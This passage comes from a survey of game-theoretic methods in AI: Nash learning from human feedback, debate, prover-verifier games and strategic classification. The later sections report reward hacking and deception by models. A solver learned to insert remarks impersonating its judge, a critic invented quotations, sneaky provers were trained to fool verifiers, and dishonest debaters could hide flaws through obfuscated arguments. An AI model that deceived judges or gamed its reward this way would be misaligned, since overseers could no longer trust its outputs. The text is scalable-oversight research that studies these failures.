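where $q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human players. The solution is $\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the values of the two moves are 0.5 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent chooses the better move 11% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it does so 23% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.02$, 94%. The penalty has the same form as the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, but here it pulls towards human habits instead of randomness. It selects an equilibrium as well as steadying the learning.

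Cicero, which combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiated, played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is evidence that it played well against those people, but little evidence of how it would do against opponents who had studied its weaknesses.

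Experiments by Piche and colleagues suggest that the anchor still matters for newer models. Their language models began with cooperative habits learned from human text, and reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward removed those habits.

### A test of stability or a target

The best argument for equilibrium in these games is that checking for it shows whether anyone has a reason to deviate. Two agents that always cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earn 3 points each a round, and so do two that play tit-for-tat. But the owner of an agent facing an unconditional cooperator could gain 2 points a round by replacing it with a defector. Against tit-for-tat, the replacement would gain nothing if the game is likely enough to continue. The two pairs have the same average payoffs but different Nash gaps, the measure suggested above for pairs of networks. Piche and colleagues found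 this weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model that greedy agents could exploit because it was too cooperative.

Critics such as Garrido-Merchán reply that two players who always defect pass the same test while earning 1 each. They argue that a developer who wants high total welfare, or a high reward against particular partners, should measure that instead.

The test also does not show whether learners will stay at an equilibrium. In an example from Piliouras and colleagues, drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's travel cost is $x^p$ if $x$ drivers use the road. An even split is the equilibrium and minimises total cost. But if drivers react too strongly to the previous day's traffic, most of them switch roads together every day. In the extreme case, the average cost is $2^p$ times the minimum, or 16 times for $p = 4$.

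When learners are scored against named partners, their ranking can depend on who takes part. In Chicken, the learner that Lee and colleagues built came third with an average payoff of 1.52, but first with 1.81 when SHAPER, which rarely swerved, was absent. A developer who reports such a score should therefore also report the list of partners. In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, the same learner had the highest average payoff although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. That is no defect by the standard of welfare or reward, because two players who earn 3 each both do better than one who wins by 2.10 to 1.30.

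## Human preferences treated as a game between answers

The games in the previous section came with payoffs. But a developer who wants a chatbot to give answers people like has only people's choices between pairs of answers, and must turn those choices into a quantity that a program can maximise.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula

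$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}},$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

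### When no score fits

Scores put all answers in a single order, but a group's majority preferences may not form one, even if each member's preferences do. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A score $r$ that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

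Suppose preferences form a less even cycle, in which 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting reward model gives B and C equal scores and A a score 0.41 lower.

| Comparison | People's preference | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 80% | 60% |

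The fitted scores put the first pair in the wrong order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the fit matches each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, so the result depends on which answers the developer collected. C scores highest if half of them are A and the rest are split evenly. B scores highest if half are C, and A scores highest if 80% are B.

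### The preference game

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a game. Two policies each propose an answer to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. For the cycle above, the row player's payoffs are then:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
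| B | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the row player chooses A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. To break even against A it needs $0.3c = 0.1b$, and to break even against B it needs $0.1a = 0.2c$. So $b = 3c$ and $a = 2c$, and the equilibrium is A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. This mixture also breaks even against C, so people are evenly split whatever the opponent answers. C wins the most one-sided comparison but gets the least weight, because a little C is enough to cancel A's advantage over B.

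The three percentages in this example add up to 210%. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so at least a tenth of the people in this population must have circular preferences themselves. Majorities of 55%, 60% and 65% would not require anyone to have circular preferences, and they give the same equilibrium because every margin is halved.

### Voting by lottery

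Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 studied this equilibrium as a voting rule, the maximal lottery. It picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. If one option (the Condorcet winner) beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the preference game yields a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random.

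They explain that RLHF behaves like a different voting rule, the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although most people put blue first. Without green, blue would win by 3 points to 2. The maximal lottery picks blue in both cases.

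Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 artificial comparisons for each population. The model settled on red when trained with RLHF and on blue when trained with a game-based method. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained with the game-based method named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always named the same one.

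They treat red's victory as a failure of RLHF, but red could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last. The game can't be used to decide which rule is fairer, because a developer who adopts it has already chosen to follow majorities.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues begin with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. They then look for the equilibrium of a game with the payoff

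$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two policies, $\mu$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalties. The penalties keep both policies close to answers that the preference model can judge reliably, and they guarantee a unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, the kind that magnetic mirror descent reaches with a fixed magnet.

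The penalties also move the equilibrium. In the example, if $\mu$ gives each answer equal probability and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium becomes about 24% A, 48% B and 28% C. An opponent that always answered B would then win 53% of comparisons.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps with a step size $\eta$:

- It mixes the current policy $\pi_t$ with the starting model to form an opponent, $\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
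- It makes answers more likely the more often they beat that opponent, $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)}$.

The latest policy provably converges to the equilibrium, so the developer doesn't have to store and average past models. After $T$ rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every answer, which a network can't do. In the version for networks, the policy and the opponent each write an answer, and the preference model compares them. Apart from the penalty, training makes the policy's answer more likely if its predicted chance of winning is above one half, and less likely if it is below.

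Munos and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. They varied $\beta$, the weight of the starting model in the opponent.

| Weight $\beta$ of the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

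The policy in the last row trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit flaws in the preference model. Mixed opponents seem to reduce this problem.

The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the 59.8% result, which is the best from several settings. Munos and colleagues write that they did not intend to show that one method is better than the other. The two methods relied on different learned models, and the researchers didn't tune either one intensively.

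### One policy on both sides

Training two language models against each other takes twice the memory and risks the instability seen in GANs. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one model is enough, because swapping the players' answers swaps their payoffs. If both players start with the same policy and use the same no-regret algorithm, they face the same problem and make the same update in every round. The developer can therefore run a single copy against itself, and by the regret theorem its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

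Their method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each with the share of comparisons it wins against the others. In the example, if the policy gave A, B and C equal probability, their average win rates would be 43%, 53% and 53%, so the policy would move towards B and C. If it later gave B a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, A would have the highest win rate, at 55%. An answer's reward therefore changes with the policy, unlike a fixed score.

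On small problems with three options and cyclic preferences, the method came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model typically settled on one option. On simulated robot tasks where the preferences came from an ordinary reward, the method learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model approach in most cases. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some comparisons at random, the reward-model approach did better on some tasks, probably because fitting a model averages out noise. They did not test language models.

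Swamy and colleagues also point out that RLHF may approach the equilibrium on average if the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the latest answers and refitting the scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fresh data rather than from dropping the reward model.

### Tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

In the most detailed recent test, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method proposed in 2024, and applied it to two open models. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a stronger "teacher" model adds its own, and an annotator model rates them all. The model is then trained to favour the higher-rated answer in pairs whose ratings clearly differ.

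Their main measure is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers. After three rounds, the rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The tuned Llama outscored a version nearly nine times its size. In a separate set of runs, the score fell by 6 to 10 points when they left out the teacher's answers, left out pairs from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs that the teacher had won.

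GPT-4o was the teacher, annotator and judge in the main runs, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. With open models as teacher and annotator, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral 82%. Each result comes from a single run in 2024, on models that are small by 2026 standards. Published tests on today's leading models are hard to find. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to image generators and describes related work on games with more than two players.

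These results provide little evidence about cycles, because the annotator gives each answer a single rating and the ratings for one prompt can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also note that the practical method lacks the convergence guarantees of the theoretical one, partly because it keeps one version of the model instead of a mixture of all of them. The gains are evidence for repeated training on fresh, rated answers, but not for the equilibrium itself.

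### What the equilibrium keeps and loses

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties survive if the payoff is some other function of the preference probability. The equilibrium still always picks a Condorcet winner, if there is one, as long as an answer that most people prefer earns at least as much as a tie and an answer that most people reject earns less than a tie. The equilibrium can therefore pick the right winner even if the preference model's estimate of the size of every majority is wrong.

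If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural target is the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. When payoffs are continuous at a tie, guaranteeing that the equilibrium uses only these answers also requires the payoffs for winning and losing a given comparison to average to the payoff for a tie. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee this balance. A model that favours whichever answer it reads first would break it, though a developer could correct this by averaging the model's predictions over both orders.

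If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the equilibrium always gives the first, so it does not reproduce the spread of opinion. One might instead want a model that gives each answer in proportion to its support. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would give answer $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which here means 51% and 49%.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can make this target the unique equilibrium in every case. A payoff that also used the number of possible answers could, but that number is enormous and unknown for a language model. They add that a modified version of RLHF matches the target under the Bradley-Terry model. The game therefore preserves diversity when majorities conflict, but not when a minority loses every vote.

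### How common cycles are

Without cycles or ties, there is always a Condorcet winner, and the unpenalised game has a single best answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows, under assumptions such as every ranking being equally common. Real rankings are less varied, since nearly everyone prefers a clear answer to gibberish. A cycle among bad answers is harmless, because the equilibrium gives them zero probability.

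No one seems to have made the measurements that would settle the matter. Munos and colleagues found that their preference model predicted human choices between summaries with a peak accuracy of about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. If cycles were common and strong in those data, the gap would probably be larger, although neither model is a perfect test.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds cycles in the repeated choices of language models and explains them as a mixture of several consistent rankings. The finding matters when a model makes the comparisons in place of people, but it isn't evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles.

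Preference games and RLHF can favour different policies even when people's preferences contain no cycles, if the developer limits which policies the model can adopt. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The model must either give the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third, or always give the third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 compared with 0.69, but people prefer the third answer to one drawn from the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can have a similar effect.

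### An opponent without interests

Nobody is in conflict in this game, because the developer controls both policies, which in self-play are the same model. The policies never respond to each other's arguments, as they would in a debate between models. The people who judge the answers do disagree, but they supply the payoffs and are not players. The opponent is a device for combining the judges' preferences.

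One can define the result without players, as the maximal lottery. One can also describe training as maximising a single function, a policy's win rate against whichever answer does best against it. This fits the narrower optimisation view, much as the worst-case loss did for adversarial training. But the function doesn't reduce to a fixed score for each answer, and the proof that a solution exists and the algorithms for finding it both came from game theory.

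The equilibrium's randomness also divides answers among groups whose majorities conflict. In poker, randomising keeps opponents from exploiting a predictable player, but a chatbot's user gains nothing from predicting its answer and may even prefer a consistent one. Whether dividing answers this way is fair is a question about voting.

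## Games designed to reward honest argument

Training on human preferences works only as well as people can judge the answers. Few people can check a long proof or a large program, so a model may get more reward for being convincing than for being right. Some researchers hope to prevent this with games whose payoffs make honest argument the best strategy.

Designers of these games start with the behaviour they want and look for payoffs that make it an equilibrium, as economists do in mechanism design. This reverses the usual order of work in a game like poker, where the rules fix the payoffs and researchers look for the equilibrium. A familiar example of mechanism design is letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The first child does best by cutting evenly, even without caring about fairness.

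### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI debaters to argue before a human judge. Both see the same question and state an answer, and their answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a false answer loses to an opponent who exposes it, and both debaters are honest at equilibrium.

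A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 16, and Alice says 7 when the correct answer is 6. Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They then repeat this with the half he chose.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
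|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. If Alice had said 6 and split every count correctly, Bob could not have won. For numbers below $2^{1000}$, a debate would need only 1,000 splits.

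Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. Let $H$ be a judge who can do only quick calculations. If one model supplies evidence $x$ for its answer to question $q$, the judge can settle questions for which good evidence is quick to check. If an opponent may reply with $y$, Alice wins when

$$\exists x \; \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

meaning that some statement by Alice survives every reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

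They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. The players chose pixels by searching through thousands of continuations and consulting the judge, without any training or prompting, so the result concerns nearly optimal play.

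### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To expose a false count of the primes below $2^{1000}$, Bob must know which half of each range Alice has miscounted, and no known method can count that many primes in a reasonable time.

Dishonest debaters can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, and a standard test quickly shows both debaters that it isn't. But suppose Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and finding it means factoring the number,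 a problem so hard that RSA encryption relies on its difficulty. Her opponent, Bob, can only guess. If Alice keeps dividing the disputed range into ten, Bob's chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), lets an honest debater win in a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But this requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed part.

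### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has three steps:

- Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
- Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains the difference between the new and old estimates if it is in the direction she named, and loses it otherwise.
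- Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

For the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with being certain that the number isn't prime, and it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one claim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge learns whether it is true. Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. Alice can profit only by having a better idea than Bob of where the factor is.

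Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers nearly all questions correctly. The theorem makes demanding assumptions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she raises, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, for some small $\rho$. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has $\rho = 10$.

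If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose, but a suitable estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from winning on average. The protocol therefore becomes less useful before it becomes less safe. Long mathematical proofs are likely to be affected, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer instead.

The guarantees also weaken as the debate grows. An honest prover can secure a payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, which is 1/4,096 for $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

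The proof constructs Bob with online gradient descent and a regret bound, the same kind of tool that connects low regret to equilibrium in zero-sum games. But every step of the construction compares Bob's estimates with the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot be run". They show that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training. However, their models were small and their debates were too shallow to test obfuscation, and they don't think the result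 refutes the theory.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier games also reward arguments that a weaker judge can check, but the players don't exchange arguments. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained both on school mathematics problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

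Each round began with fresh copies of both models. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from provers in earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to check as those of the model before training and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the prover rewarded only for correct answers, and Kirchner and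 colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". In a separate pilot study, people found sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but the study had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that if the prover can be any function, a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier exists exactly when the helpful prover is always right and convincing and no wrong solution can fool the verifier. In practice, a reward that largely met the theorem's conditions worked worse than one that broke them. With the first reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise these styles instead of mistakes. Training also went badly when the verifier was as large as the prover or had only a ten-thousandth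 of its computation, though better settings might have helped.

### Prompted, selected and trained debaters

Many early debate experiments used hidden information. In the design described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

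Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate of this kind helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported more mixed results the same year for debates without hidden information. Neither group trained its debaters to play the game. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group, Khan's team sampled several arguments and kept those that did best with a judge, while Kenton's had a language model pick the most persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters, also using questions about stories hidden from the judge, and found that judges became more accurate.

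Two experiments from 2026 used debaters without training them:

- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised the judges' scores on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and not at all in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong.
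- Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques for 28 questions. On programming problems, choosing the solution that a weak judge liked best lowered accuracy, and letting the judge read a critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference.

The choice of judge may matter too. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that experiments with AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps people.

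The most informative test of training is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning to train one Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. Only a comparison run used the correct answers in the reward.

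| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

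The payoffs affected behaviour more than the instructions did. A critic that was told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, and a solver that was told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems. But the payoffs rewarded persuasion rather than honesty. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

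Kenton and colleagues also found that training with critics that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than training without a critic. This result may be compatible with Arcadia Alignment's finding that stronger critiques made no difference, although the two seem to conflict. Choosing among existing solutions can't reproduce what happens when a solver spends thousands of steps learning a fixed critic's weaknesses.

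### From optimal play to training

A theorem about optimal play doesn't establish what training will produce. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they knew of no theory showing that self-play would settle at an equilibrium. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one can then win by lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by pairing solvers and critics from different stages of training and found no clear sign of them.

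Reaching the equilibrium does not ensure honest argument if the judge has exploitable weaknesses. If a judge favours long critiques, for example, writing long critiques can be the best strategy, and better training will make the critic more misleading. Evidence that training converges therefore has to come with evidence that the judge is reliable.

Researchers could test both by training a new opponent against each frozen player, as in the Nash-gap test for GANs. If the verdicts remain accurate, the result doesn't depend on a weak opponent. The same test would make the prover-estimator theorem more useful. In theory, a developer can tell from the prover's payoff whether it answers correctly, but only if the estimator is close to a best response. Otherwise a high payoff may just mean the estimator is poor.

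To test for obfuscation, researchers would need long arguments with planted flaws that the debaters can't easily find. They would also need to measure how stable real arguments are, since the theorem guarantees an honest prover little if $\rho$ is large. Mathematics is a convenient place to start, but developers most want debate for questions without known answers. To test debate for that use, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training reward.

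## Whether the players really choose: people, input features and language models

The players in these games differ in how much they choose for themselves. People choose how to respond to a rule, a model's input features choose nothing, and language models fall somewhere in between.

### People and published rules

Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification in 2016. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a version in which an institution discloses a classifier and people then change how they present themselves to get a better decision. The institution wants the classifier that is most accurate after people have made these changes. This is a Stackelberg game because the institution moves first and people respond.

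Suppose a person with features $x$ can present features $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, and acceptance is worth 1. If $f(x') = 1$ means acceptance and $f(x') = 0$ means rejection, the person chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Suppose a university's applicants have true test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who would score at least 60 without coaching are qualified. Coaching teaches only how to pass the test, and each extra point costs 0.1. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant, so applicants will buy up to ten points if that gets them in, and otherwise none.

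| Published pass mark | True scores that get in | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and above | 10% |
| 65 | 55 and above | 5% |
| 70 | 60 and above | None |
| 75 | 65 and above | 5% |

A university that anticipates coaching sets the mark at 70 and makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to pay an average of 0.5 for coaching that they wouldn't need if nobody gamed the test.

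The result also depends on what the effort achieves. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people as choosing between gaming, real improvement and doing nothing, based on how much effort each takes and how well it works. If the university's applicants could gain real knowledge with the same effort, everyone who reached 60 would be qualified, and the original pass mark would misclassify no one.

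Keeping people uncertain about the rule can reduce errors and costs. In an example from *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), accuracy was 62.9% for a classifier that ignored gaming and 88.4% for one that anticipated it. It rose to 99.2% when people knew only that the institution would use one of three classifiers. But *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* finds that hiding a fixed classifier stops helping once people pool what they know. Drawing a classifier at random avoids this problem, and the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one.

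There is good field evidence that people respond to such rules. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits. In 2011, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported that an abrupt break had appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold, around the time that local officials received the formula. The players included officials as well as applicants. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight offered people rewards that depended on what an algorithm inferred from their phone use. People changed how they used their phones, and rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change worked better than standard ones.

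But people don't always respond as the formula assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people manipulate in ways that depart substantially from rational behaviour. It replaces the usual best response with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. An institution that assumes people calculate perfectly may set its pass mark too high.

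### Retraining on people's responses

Many institutions don't model people's responses at all. They collect new data and retrain. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues called the general problem performative prediction, because the prediction changes what it is trying to predict. If a developer deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, the data then come from a distribution $D(\theta)$. Retraining chooses the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

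$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z; \theta)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it fits the data that it produces. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce.

Suppose the university starts with a pass mark of 60 and each year chooses the mark that would have worked best on the previous year's scores. In the first year, all the applicants who buy coaching score exactly 60 and none of them are qualified, so a slightly higher mark would have kept them out. The next year's applicants aim for the new mark, and it rises a little each year until it reaches 65. Half of those who buy coaching are then qualified, so raising the mark again would exclude as many qualified applicants as unqualified ones. Retraining stops there with 5% of decisions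 wrong, although a mark of 70 would have led to no wrong decisions.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's responses are weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. Three numbers matter:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift, in earth mover's distance, when the model moves by one unit.
- The loss curves upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$.
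- The gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the data or the model change.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. The optimal model is also close to the stable one when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Suppose a bank predicts that borrowers will default with probability $\theta$ and charges more interest when $\theta$ is higher, which makes default more likely. The actual probability of default is $0.2 + 0.4\theta$. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so retraining converges because the sensitivity, 0.4, is below 1. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching one third. At one third, the prediction is correct on average and the expected squared error is 0.222.

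The optimal prediction is 0, even though a fifth of borrowers would still default. The expected error is only 0.2, because cheaper loans make repayment more predictable. A bank that only retrains will not find this prediction. A low error doesn't show that a prediction is accurate on average, since a model can reduce its error by changing people's behaviour.

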